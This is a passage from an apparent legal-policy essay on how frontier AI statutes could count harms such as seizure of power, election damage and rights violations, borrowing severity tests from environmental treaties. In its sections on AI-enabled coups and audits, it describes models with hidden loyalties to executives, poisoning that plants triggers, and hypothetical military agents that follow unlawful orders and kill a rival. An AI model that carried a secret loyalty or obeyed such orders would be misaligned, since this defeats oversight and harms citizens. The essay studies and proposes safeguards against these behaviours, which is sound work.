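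If a developer identifies privacy as a systemic risk of its model, it must work out how the harm could happen, test for it, estimate its probability and severity, and hold the model back if the risk is unacceptable. The code is a little more flexible here than for the four required risks, since a developer can use other criteria where measurable levels do not suit the harm. If the developer decides that the risk is not systemic, it does not have to do most of this work.

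The drafters largely kept their reading of Article 3(65). Under the final code, an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk is that it is specific to high-impact capabilities. A developer could therefore put discrimination on its list, note that older models also discriminate, and consider it no further. The developer's report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, must at least describe how it identified its risks, and the office can question the reasoning. But in a statement published with the code, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to confirm that the duties cover only risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

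Outsiders will find it hard to tell how companies use this discretion. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and CSET criticizes how little the public can check as a result. In July 2025, OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic voiced support for the code, while Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to comply with the Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act allowed the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2, 2026.

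Europe's experience suggests that naming rights in an American definition would not guarantee that developers assess them. The European statute names rights, but another phrase in the same sentence gave the drafters grounds to make assessing most of them optional. A legislature that wanted rights harms to count whenever a model reaches enough people would have to state that a harm need not depend on the model's most advanced abilities.

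### Reporting violations of rights

The code's incident rules are simpler and in one respect stronger. A signatory must report to the AI Office within 15 days of learning that its model led, directly or indirectly, to a breach of EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights". Reasonable suspicion that the model was responsible is enough, even if nobody was injured or lost money. The same deadline applies to serious harm to health, expressly including mental health, while the American acts leave unclear whether mental health counts. Deaths require a report within 10 days, serious cybersecurity breaches within five, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two.

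The underlying duty comes from the Act itself, as CDT notes, so it also binds developers that refuse to sign the code.

Suppose a bank uses a general-purpose model to screen loan applications, and the model causes it to reject women unlawfully. In Europe, the developer would have to report this once it knew, while in California it would have nothing to report. But the European developer might never hear about the rejections, and if it did, it would have to judge for itself whether the bank had broken the law.

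The list of incidents also omits damage to democracy as such, though it includes violations of rights. A developer must assess before release whether its model could help deceive millions of voters. If someone later uses the model in such a campaign, the developer must report it only if the campaign breaches a law protecting rights or causes another listed harm.

### How experts rank these risks

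Naming societal harms in the definition is worthwhile only if they are not minor compared with weapons and cyberattacks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts from 37 countries, conducted between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts rated the severity of 24 kinds of AI risk over five years on a scale from 1 to 5, first assuming that governments and companies took no new measures.

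| Risk | Average severity | Estimated chance of a catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The risks in this group are too close in severity to rank, but two of the five most severe are societal harms that the state laws leave out. If governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the estimate for power centralization would fall only to 11%, compared with 12% for weapons and cyberattacks. The researchers also asked everyone to choose their three greatest concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities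 (tied at 21.6%).

The absolute probabilities are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than experienced forecasters do, and that people worried about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey. Experts also rated severity only in their own fields, where their concern may be greatest. The question about top concerns avoids that last problem because everyone chose from the full list, and power centralization still came second. That category is broad, though, and includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as control by a few. "False information" covers a model's unintended errors, not deliberate propaganda.

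To compare such different harms, the researchers adapted a common scale from two earlier frameworks. This scale comes close to the conversion a legislature would need to compare societal harms with deaths and dollar losses.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
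| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting more than 1 million people, or widespread surveillance |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse | Total surveillance state |

The state laws' casualty threshold of just over 50 falls in the "substantial" row, beside systematic voter suppression, and their $1 billion threshold falls in the "severe" row, beside an authoritarian takeover. By this measure, the laws already cover physical and financial harms that are no worse than some political harms they leave out. But the experts did not vote on these equivalences, and the researchers doubt some of them, suggesting that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

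The experts also gave companies that build general-purpose models high or primary responsibility for nearly all 24 risks, and thought governments and regulators should share it. Power centralization is the hardest of these risks to address through duties on developers. Saeri and colleagues attribute its persistence partly to the cost of computing power and to the advantages that early leaders accumulate, and conclude that technical safeguards on a model cannot remove these causes. A frontier law could require developers to report on concentration of power, but reducing it would also take competition and labor policy.

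## The case for treating seizure and concentration of power as a legal harm

People who want the law to count power as a harm worry about both its seizure and its concentration. Seizure means taking or keeping control of a state by unlawful or unconstitutional means, while concentration can be entirely lawful. Competition and labor policy can slow lawful concentration, but they would do little to stop someone from using AI to take over a government. The case for a legal rule is much stronger for seizure, because a legislature can state fairly precisely what it forbids.

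### A takeover without casualties

Suppose a president loses an election and uses frontier models to stay in office. The president uses them to search the law for pretexts to annul the count, draft the orders, do the work of officials who resign in protest, and track anyone who tries to organize a strike. Nobody dies and no property is destroyed, but more than 300 million people lose the power to remove their government, and with it the means of correcting almost any other harm it does to them.

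This takeover meets neither threshold in the three state acts. It also involves none of the listed conduct, because the models did not help with any weapon and obeyed their users throughout. A lawyer might argue that a faction that takes over an army's drones has caused a loss of government property, but that loss would be measured only by the price of the drones.

The acts probably cover some violent takeovers. If military robots secretly obeyed the head of the company that built them and killed 60 people on that person's orders, they would have evaded the control of their user, the army. The acts may therefore cover a coup like this but omit one that succeeds without violence.

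### Why AI could make coups easier

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, gives the fullest account of the danger. It starts from an old limit on rulers, who need other people's help to take and hold power. A general who plans a coup has to recruit officers, any of whom may refuse or inform on the others, and the officers need soldiers who will obey. A dictator needs police, clerks and workers, who can leak information, stall or strike. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they are rare in established democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same.

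AI could weaken this limit by replacing the helpers with systems that obey one leader. Nobody would have to plan a coup at the start. In one of the report's scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during a period of international tension, and the head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that they follow presidential orders. The designers train the robots to obey both the law and the president without settling which takes priority, so in some situations they carry out illegal orders.

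A model could also have a hidden loyalty, meaning that it appears to serve its owner while working for someone else. Forethought considers executives at AI companies the most likely culprits. An executive whose AI systems had replaced most of the company's engineers could tell those systems to build the loyalty into the next model, which would pass it on to its successors. If an army later bought one of those successors, the army's inspectors would be looking for a loyalty introduced several generations earlier.

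Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to models far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy. They could use these models to take over an army's robots or secretly build a force of their own. Companies have good reasons to restrict public access to dangerous models, but those restrictions may not apply to the chief executive or the head of state. Exclusive access also makes the other two dangers worse, since whoever has the best models can give AI systems hidden loyalties that nobody else's tools will detect.

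These scenarios show how a takeover could work but not how likely one is. They assume AI that outperforms top human experts in fields that matter for seizing power, and some also assume that armies and governments have handed much of their work to it. Full automation may not be necessary, though, because a few battalions have been enough for a coup when other forces did not intervene.

A president could gain a great deal of power from less capable systems. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2025) argues that the federal bureaucracy has been too large and too independent for any president to control fully, and that AI could apply a president's preferences to decisions across every agency. AI could also let agencies pursue every violation of every law, which they have never had the staff to do. Rozenshtein believes that these changes need no superhuman AI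 and "fit comfortably within current constitutional doctrine". A law against coups would miss much of the erosion of democracy, which now happens more often through leaders who gradually expand their own powers than through classic coups (*Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, 2026).

### What existing law covers

American law already forbids many ways of taking power, and it limits a few ways of accumulating it.

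| Law | What it forbids or limits | Where it stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treason | Waging war on the United States or aiding its enemies | A takeover without war or a foreign enemy |
| Insurrection | Inciting, assisting or joining a rebellion against federal authority | Probably a takeover by paperwork |
| Seditious conspiracy | An agreement between two or more people to overthrow the government by force | A lone plotter, or a plot without force |
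| Posse Comitatus Act | Using the military to enforce domestic law without legal authority | Deployments that another statute allows, such as the Insurrection Act |
| Antitrust | Monopolizing a market by excluding rivals; mergers that reduce competition | A monopoly won with a better product; political and military power |
| Campaign finance | Large donations to candidates; foreign money in elections | Unlimited independent spending |

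AI could weaken the criminal law against coups as well as the practical check on them. An officer who recruits 40 others to overthrow the government by force has committed seditious conspiracy before any troops move, and each recruit is a possible witness. Someone who gives the same instructions to 40,000 AI agents may not have conspired with anyone, because American law does not treat an AI system as a person. In that case, prosecutors would lose both a charge that lets them act early and the people who could testify.

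The law is even harder to enforce against a sitting president. Courts can block unlawful orders, as the Supreme Court did in 1952 when President Truman seized the country's steel mills. But Rozenshtein counts that case among the exceptions to the courts' long record of deferring to presidents who invoke emergencies or national security. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for their other official acts. Presidents can also pardon people who help them. In January 2025 President Trump pardoned some people convicted of seditious conspiracy over the attack on the Capitol and commuted the sentences of others.

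Concentration of power by lawful means is mostly left to antitrust law, which was never a general limit on power. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that AI will let those with the most capital capture most of the value of other people's writing, research and data. It says that US courts dramatically relaxed antitrust enforcement in the internet era, and cites a 2004 Supreme Court opinion warning that heavy intervention could discourage investment. Antitrust may even obstruct a remedy, since journalists or researchers who want to bargain jointly with AI companies need assurance that doing so is legal. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recalls a New Deal-era view of antitrust as a way to discipline private power as well as to make markets efficient. Even if courts revived that view, antitrust would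 not stop one company from becoming indispensable to the army by winning every contract fairly.

### Testing a published definition

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne define a coup, roughly, as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* adopts their definition because it gives a clear test of when a coup has happened. But copying it into a statute would leave out two of the three groups that worry Forethought most, since a president who cancels an election is already the sitting executive and the head of an AI company is outside the state.

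Stead and Hobbs give a much broader, three-part definition in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. First, AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire economic, political, military or ideological power. Second, that actor or group must use the power to "severely disempower a majority of people". Third, the resulting order must become entrenched, so that it "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

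The part about acquiring power could go into a statute with little change, since the state acts already include a test of whether a model materially contributed to a harm. "A majority of people" is harder to apply because it could mean most people in one country or most people alive. Either reading would exclude a regime that stripped a 20% minority of its vote. The entrenchment requirement means that no independent court could find the definition met, because if such a court can still hear a case against the new rulers, someone is still contesting their power.

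The definition also doesn't require anyone to break the law, so a company that grew dominant through honest trade could meet it. Stead and Hobbs wrote it to help researchers map risks, and it suits that purpose. It could also work in risk assessments, where a developer has to ask whether an outcome is foreseeable and no judge has to find that it has happened. But it would give officials too much discretion if they used it as grounds for a fine or a blocking order.

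A statute could avoid most of these problems by listing acts. It could define seizure of power as using force, threats, fraud or unauthorized access to computer systems to cancel or overturn a lawful election, stop a legislature or court from sitting, or take command of armed forces without legal authority. A court could apply that definition without counting casualties or predicting how long the regime will last. The definition leaves out lawful concentration of power, and probably should. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, "concentration alone does not establish catastrophe", and anyone who predicts that it will lead to catastrophe has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail.

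### Ways to write the rule

The simplest change would be to add seizure of power to the definition of catastrophic risk. Every duty and protection that depends on that definition would then cover seizure of power too. The drafters would also have to exempt it from the casualty and dollar thresholds and from the list of conduct, which would otherwise still exclude it.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives that year, does not take this step. It keeps the state laws' thresholds but adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the listed conduct. That addition could cover a group that uses a model to develop tools for hacking an army's drones, even if people direct every step. It would apply only if the attack could kill or seriously injure enough people, or destroy enough property, to meet the thresholds.

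The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any unauthorized modification of a model's weights, even if it hurts nobody. This would cover a hidden loyalty added by a spy or a rogue engineer, but it might not cover one added by a chief executive, who can authorize the change. The bill would also require a yearly independent audit of whether the company follows its own framework, but the bill's definitions don't require that framework to address hidden loyalties as such.

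A specific duty to look for secret loyalties would fill this gap if auditors could find them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of widely different sizes. A true secret loyalty, which needs no trigger, would require a model able to scheme on its master's behalf, and Banerjee and Aarne judged that models could not yet do this. They recommend voluntary federal guidance and describe all the main defenses as significantly underdeveloped. A mandatory audit might therefore be premature, because a clean result could create false confidence.

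Finding a hidden loyalty in an AI model depends as much on auditors' access as on their technique. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes a test in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. Auditors who had the model's weights and training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. A useful statute would therefore have to guarantee auditors access to weights and training data. The foundation also argues that executive agencies will look hard for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but have no incentive to look for loyalty to the president. It wants Congress to give the job to the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or to a similarly independent body.

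A legislature could require developers to train models not to help with an unconstitutional seizure of power. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes more broadly that AI agents should obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law even when the person in charge tells them not to. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever it serves their user and they expect to get away with it. In one of its examples, a president orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival, an order that human officers might have refused. The agents hack the rival's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

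Law-following AI would restore some of the check that human helpers provide. *Law-Following AI* makes its strongest case for requiring it in government, where legal immunity often prevents victims from suing afterward. It proposes that anyone deploying an agent there should first have to show that the agent follows the law. The paper would let agents take some legal risk, and it leaves open which laws they should follow beyond the most basic ones. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, calls legal compliance a "lower bound" for safe AI and says that it cannot replace regulation of the companies themselves.

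Model refusals would fail where the law has gaps. Forethought points out that inserting a secret loyalty might not be illegal. Parts of a plot can also look like ordinary lobbying or security research, so a model may not detect a problem in any one conversation. Forethought recommends that companies also keep logs and review patterns of use. Texas already has a related ban, HB 149, which prohibits using AI to infringe constitutional rights, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws*. The statute applies only when that is the system's sole intended purpose, so it would rarely cover a general-purpose model.

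**Disclosure of internal use.** Large developers already send the state summaries of their internal use of models. A legislature could require these summaries to include a few facts relevant to a takeover: how far the company's best internal model is ahead of its public one, who can use it without safeguards, and whether anyone reviews what senior executives do with it. Forethought recommends that companies share similar information about capabilities and computing power. No official would have to decide what counts as a seizure of power, and the state would also learn about lawful concentration of power. The weakness of this option is that the executives who might abuse a model would also supervise the report.

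**Duties on government users.** The remaining approach regulates the government as the buyer of AI. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) would forbid the executive branch to use advanced AI for certain purposes until Congress approved the particular system by statute. The restricted uses would likely include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. Officials who willfully broke the rule, and vendors who willfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. O'Keefe presents this partly as a correction to the earlier proposal, because a law-following AI can still exploit every loophole in the law. O'Keefe acknowledges the objection that Congress is gridlocked and lacks expertise, and proposes a new congressional research office with separate majority and minority staffs.

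A narrower proposal, reported by the online magazine Responsible Statecraft, would require Congress to pass a joint resolution before the Pentagon could use fully autonomous weapons. Forethought also recommends that the military buy AI from several independent companies and that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup.

### When the government is the danger

These rules would be hardest to apply when people disagree about who the lawful government is. If two candidates both claim to have won, each will accuse the other of seizing power, and a model trained to prevent seizures of power has to choose a side or help neither. Supporters of law-following AI reply that law is better than morality at settling such disputes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* points to law's "established processes for authoritatively resolving disputes".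 A rule could tie legitimacy to certified results and final court judgments, and require models to refuse to help either side use force in the meantime. That would work in a close election with independent courts, but badly if a president had already packed the courts or intimidated the officials who certify the vote.

An incumbent could also use the rule against opponents, by calling a general strike an attempted coup and demanding that AI companies cut off its organizers. The executive branch can already put strong pressure on these companies. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. In March a federal judge had temporarily blocked the Defense Department from labeling Anthropic a supply chain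 risk, in a dispute that O'Keefe links to limits on military and intelligence uses of AI. A president can therefore punish an AI company without a new statute, but a vague one would make the punishment easier to justify. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* also describes an emergency authority that the FRONTIER Act creates, and adding seizure of power to the act's definition of catastrophe would probably extend that authority to political disputes. The danger is much smaller if the new harm triggers only assessment and disclosure.

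A statute also cannot stop a ruler who has already decided to ignore the law. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards on the way to taking power, but argues that many people seize power only when an easy chance appears, so even removable safeguards would prevent some attempts. Other safeguards are harder to remove because they depend on several institutions at once. The statute would also bind people other than the ruler. An engineer or vendor who faces prison for installing a hidden loyalty has a reason to refuse years before any coup, while courts still function. That reason is weaker if they expect a pardon, though a federal pardon would not protect them from state charges.

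The FRONTIER Act and the three state laws all exclude "lawful activity of the federal government". The exclusion is sensible because armies use weapons that kill more than 50 people, and without it a company might have to treat many ordinary defense contracts as catastrophic risks. States also have little constitutional power to direct federal operations. But the exclusion applies only if the activity is lawful, which is what people dispute during a seizure of power, and the government will always say that its orders are lawful. A developer that depends on federal contracts has little reason to disagree. The exclusion also covers the gradual route that Rozenshtein describes, in which every step may be legal.

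A legislature could reduce this problem and still keep most of the exclusion by limiting it to military and intelligence operations abroad, or to uses that Congress has specifically approved, as O'Keefe's plan would require. A more modest change would not regulate the government's conduct but would require the developer to assess what its model could do if officials gave it unlawful orders. The current wording arguably already requires this for risks above the casualty and dollar thresholds, because the exclusion does not cover unlawful activity. Narrowing the exclusion would make no difference for a bloodless takeover unless the legislature also removed those thresholds.

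## The case for a "widespread, long-lasting or severe" test

A legislature that removed the casualty and dollar thresholds for a bloodless takeover would still need some way to tell a grave harm from a minor one. Treaties on environmental damage have dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s, because poisoning a sea may kill nobody and damage nobody's property. They define the harm by how far it spreads, how long it lasts and how serious it is, rather than by deaths or financial losses. A frontier AI law could apply the same criteria to a corrupted election or a court system full of forged evidence.

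### "Or" and "and"

The 1976 Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) bans hostile manipulation of nature, such as causing floods or changing the weather, that harms another member state and has "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". The International Committee of the Red Cross factsheet *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026) lists the meanings the negotiators agreed on. "Widespread" means several hundred square kilometers, and "long-lasting" means months, or about a season. "Severe" means "serious or significant disruption or harm" to people's lives, to a country's natural or economic resources, or to its other assets. Because of the "or", meeting one of the three tests is enough.

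A year later, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions used "and". Articles 35 and 55 prohibit methods of warfare that are meant or likely to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment", so an army violates them only if the expected damage passes all three tests. The negotiators also had far larger damage in mind. According to the Stop Ecocide Foundation's *Commentary and Core Text* (2021), in the protocol's background documents "widespread" means thousands of square kilometers and "long-term" means decades. The battlefield damage in France during the First World War would not have met that standard.

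The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), kept "and" and added more conditions. Article 8(2)(b)(iv) makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause damage of this kind, but only if the damage would be "clearly excessive" compared with the expected military advantage. This provision applies only to international armed conflicts.

The Stop Ecocide Foundation, which campaigns to make mass environmental destruction an international crime, convened twelve lawyers to define ecocide for the Rome Statute. They defined it as "unlawful or wanton acts" by someone who knows that the acts are substantially likely to cause "severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment". The panel chose this wording as a compromise. It thought that damage should always have to be severe to count as ecocide, which ENMOD's "or" does not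 require, but that requiring all three conditions would exclude severe damage that lasts for generations in one place. The panel also dropped fixed area thresholds, which could exclude the poisoning of thousands of people in a single city.

The European Union's Environmental Crime Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/1203*) requires member states to punish some environmental offenses more heavily if they cause "widespread and substantial damage which is either irreversible or long-lasting". The "or" applies only to duration, so the damage must still be widespread, substantial and lasting. Destroying a large or valuable ecosystem also qualifies for the heavier punishment.

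Suppose an attack poisons a city's reservoir. The pollution covers 40 square kilometers, and 300,000 people have no safe tap water for five months. The table is based only on the size of the damage, not on each text's other conditions.

| Text | Operative words | Would the reservoir qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| ENMOD (1976) | "widespread, long-lasting or severe" | Yes, because it is severe and lasts for months |
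| Additional Protocol I (1977) | "widespread, long-term and severe" | No, because the area is too small and the time too short |
| Rome Statute (1998) | "widespread, long-term and severe" | Probably not, for the same reasons |
| Ecocide proposal (2021) | "severe and either widespread or long-term" | Yes, because it is severe and harms many people |
| EU directive (2024) | "widespread and substantial", plus "irreversible or long-lasting" | Unclear, because the directive's articles do not define "widespread" |

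The choice between "and" and "or" would matter even more for AI, because a popular model can reach hundreds of millions of people. Under ENMOD's "or", a slight political slant in the model's answers would count simply because it was widespread, and developers would have to report almost every flaw. If the test used "and" and measured duration in decades, a forged recording that decided a presidential election might not count, since the winner's term lasts only four years. The ecocide panel's wording avoids both results and is the best of the five to adapt.

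### Damage and conduct

Each of these texts requires something more than large damage. ENMOD requires hostile use, and the Rome Statute requires an attack. The EU directive applies its severity test to 20 kinds of offense, such as illegal discharges and waste dumping, each of which must already breach environmental law. The ecocide panel said that a test of damage alone would cover too much, since housing and transport links can also harm the environment severely. It therefore added "unlawful or wanton", defining "wanton" as reckless disregard for damage that clearly outweighs the social and economic benefits.

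A severity test could therefore replace the casualty and dollar thresholds in a frontier AI law, but the law would still need to limit the conduct it covers. Otherwise, a truthful campaign that changed millions of votes might count as damage to an election. Requiring an unlawful act, such as fraud or voter intimidation, would exclude that campaign. The "wanton" alternative would work badly because an official would have to weigh damage to an election against a model's economic benefits.

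The texts also differ on whether the damage must already have happened. ENMOD applies only when a technique has harmed another state, whereas Additional Protocol I covers damage that an army should expect, and the ecocide proposal covers acts that are substantially likely to cause damage. Frontier AI laws mostly regulate risks before a model's release, so the protocol and the ecocide proposal are closer templates for them.

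### "Widespread or systematic"

International criminal law has a related test for harm to people. Under Article 7 of the Rome Statute, acts such as murder, torture, imprisonment and persecution become crimes against humanity when they form part of a "widespread or systematic attack" on civilians. Persecution, which means severely and intentionally depriving people of fundamental rights because of the group they belong to, can qualify even if no one is killed or injured.

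Courts read "widespread" as referring mainly to the scale of the attack and the number of victims. "Systematic" means that the acts are organized and unlikely to have happened at random, as the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia explained in its *Kunarac* judgment of 2002. One crime can be enough if it belongs to a larger attack. In the *Akayesu* case of 1998, the tribunal for Rwanda said that an attack could be nonviolent, such as a system of apartheid, or pressure on a population to act in a particular way if it is organized systematically or on a massive scale. That remark could describe mass manipulation, but the case was about killings and rapes.

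Courts have also treated propaganda as a crime against humanity. The Nuremberg tribunal convicted the newspaper publisher Julius Streicher in 1946 for inciting the persecution of Jews, and in 2007 the Rwanda tribunal's appeals judges upheld a persecution conviction over radio broadcasts. In both cases the propaganda accompanied mass murder. Under the ICC's rules, persecution must be connected to another listed act or another crime within the court's jurisdiction, and the wider attack must further the policy of a state or organization. A disinformation campaign unconnected to any other crime would probably not qualify as persecution.

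"Systematic" could still be a useful word in an AI law. Before releasing a model, a developer can test whether it could run a coordinated operation with thousands of fake identities, even though nobody yet knows how many people such an operation would deceive. The word would not cover accidental harms, such as unintended bias.

### A poor enforcement record

States and courts have rarely enforced the environmental tests. A state that suspects a violation of ENMOD can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto, but no state is known to have done so. ENMOD's members have held only two review conferences, in 1984 and 1992. The ICRC notes that when the UN asked in 2013 whether to hold a third, fewer than the required ten states said yes.

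The "and" test has done little better. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal concluded that the environmental damage from NATO's bombing campaign did not meet the test in Additional Protocol I. The ICC has never convicted anyone under the environmental part of Article 8(2)(b)(iv). In 2024 it cited the same article in arrest warrants for Russian commanders over strikes on Ukraine's power grid, but for excessive harm to civilians and civilian property.

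There is little record yet of how the newer texts work in practice. States have not added ecocide to the Rome Statute, although Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed it in 2024. *Skeptical Thoughts on the Proposed Crime of “Ecocide” (That Isn’t)* (2021), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, called the effort "largely symbolic", because an amendment would bind only the states that accepted it and the most likely offenders would refuse. EU members had until May 2026 to put the directive into national law, so few courts can have applied it yet.

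The most successful legal response to environmental damage in war did not require the damage to be widespread, long-lasting or severe. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council made Iraq liable for any direct environmental damage from its invasion of Kuwait, and a UN commission awarded about $5 billion for such claims.

By contrast, international courts have convicted dozens of people of crimes against humanity since the 1990s, even though "widespread" has no fixed number there either. So a qualitative test can work when prosecutors bring cases and judges explain what the words mean. The environmental tests failed in large part because of Security Council vetoes, their restriction to wars between countries, and the extremely high threshold in Additional Protocol I. None of these would limit a state AI law, which an attorney general could enforce in ordinary courts.

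Such a law would also affect developers every time they assessed a model, whether or not anyone went to court. But they would still have almost no environmental rulings to show how much damage is "severe", and a company that has to interpret the word for itself will probably choose a reading that suits it.

### Applying the words to AI

No published proposal appears to apply ENMOD's wording to AI. The closest precedent is *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021), which uses EU environmental law as a model for dealing with AI's harm to society. It adopts that law's procedures but not its severity thresholds. It recommends public impact assessments, an agency to monitor AI's effects on society, and a right to challenge government uses of AI without proof of personal harm.

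*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) proposes four criteria for deciding when an AI risk is systemic: its scale and scope, whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of individual harms, whether it might be irreversible, and whether it can cascade unpredictably through connected systems. Scale and irreversibility resemble the treaties' tests of breadth and duration, and human rights guidance uses similar criteria. However, the paper draws its criteria from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, not from the law of war.

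Square kilometers are a poor measure of how widespread a harm is when it falls on a population or an institution. The ecocide definition also counts damage as widespread if "an entire ecosystem or species or a large number of human beings" suffers it. For AI, the equivalent would be harm to a whole institution, such as a state's court system, or to a large number of people. Those people are hard to count because, as Smuha points out, everyone has an interest in honest courts, including people who never enter one. A single forged document could therefore be said to harm the entire public. Counting the votes or legal cases directly affected would be more practical.

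The treaties measure duration by how long the effects last, not how long the attack takes. A false message about voting dates might circulate for two days and put the wrong person in office for four years. For an institution, the best test may be whether its ordinary procedures can repair the damage. The ecocide definition's test is whether nature can recover "within a reasonable period of time", and the counterparts of natural recovery are recounts, appeals and new elections. The damage from a false result is short-lived if a recount corrects it in ten days, but lasts the whole term if the winner takes office and no law allows a new vote. The harm from forged evidence in court lasts until judges reopen the affected cases, and some appeal deadlines may already have passed.

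A test based on lasting effects would also cover gradual harm, which the "single incident" rule in the state acts excludes. Smuha observes that AI's harm to society usually comes from repeated practices and appears only later, and the ecocide panel interpreted "acts" to include cumulative acts. But gradual harm is harder to trace to one cause, so a developer could still deny that its model made a material contribution.

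**Severity.** One way to grade severity without counting injuries is to match social disorder to financial loss. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) does this with a six-level scale. Its second level pairs more than $200 million in damage with riots and violence in several cities, and its third pairs more than $7 billion with widespread rioting or martial law. The state acts' $1 billion threshold falls between those two amounts. This approach can miss harms that cause no visible disorder, such as a court unknowingly relying on forged recordings.

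Loss of function is a better measure of severity for institutions, and loss of a legal right is a better one for individuals. An election is severely damaged if officials cannot establish who won. A person suffers a severe loss if a false record stops them from voting, even if they are unhurt and lose no money.

### A sample clause

A legislature could add the following text to the existing definition of catastrophic risk:

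> "Catastrophic risk" also includes a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to unlawful acts that cause severe, and either widespread or long-lasting, damage to an election, court or legislature, in one incident or over time. Damage is "severe" if the institution can no longer reliably perform a legal duty. It is "widespread" if it affects an entire statewide or national institution, or the votes or legal cases of more than 100,000 people. It is "long-lasting" if recounts, appeals and other ordinary procedures cannot repair it within six months. The casualty and dollar thresholds and the list of conduct do not apply to this paragraph.

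The clause covers damage to democratic institutions and some mass manipulation. It leaves out lawful concentration of power, as well as privacy violations, discrimination and small financial losses, which would need a separate clause. It keeps two numbers, 100,000 people and six months, because disputes about breadth and duration are easier to settle with specific figures than with phrases like "a large number" or "a reasonable period".

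The weakest word in the clause is "reliably". A court that accepts forged evidence still issues judgments, so without that word the clause would cover only institutions that had stopped working altogether. But the clause sets no error rate at which a court becomes unreliable. One wrong verdict in a thousand might be normal, while one in 20 would be alarming, and lawyers could argue about any rate in between. Arguments about elections would also be partisan, a problem that counting deaths and dollars avoids.

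A legislature could replace "reliably" with a benchmark for each institution. Harm to an election might meet the test if unlawful acts blocked or changed more votes than the margin of victory. That benchmark would be useful once an election is over but not before a model's release, when nobody knows the margin. Alternatively, the legislature could give assessors a list of factors, as the European Union does for "substantial" damage. EU assessors must consider, where relevant, the environment's earlier condition and the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage. Knowing the earlier condition would be especially useful for AI, because courts made mistakes and campaigns spread lies long before frontier models existed. A developer would then have to estimate how much worse its model could make these problems.

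## Irreversibility and the number of people affected as tests of severity

The sample clause protects elections, courts and legislatures, so it would not apply if an AI system exposed the private data of millions of people. Human rights guidance and European AI rules grade harms of that kind without relying on a count of deaths or dollars. Their criteria are how grave the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether it can be undone.

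### Where the criteria come from

Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should judge the severity of a harm by its "scale, scope and irremediable character". The UN's guide to the principles, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), defines scale as gravity and scope as the number of people affected. A harm is irremediable to the extent that nobody can restore the victims to their earlier position or an equivalent one. Money counts as a remedy only if it can restore them in this way. One of these characteristics can be enough to make a harm severe.

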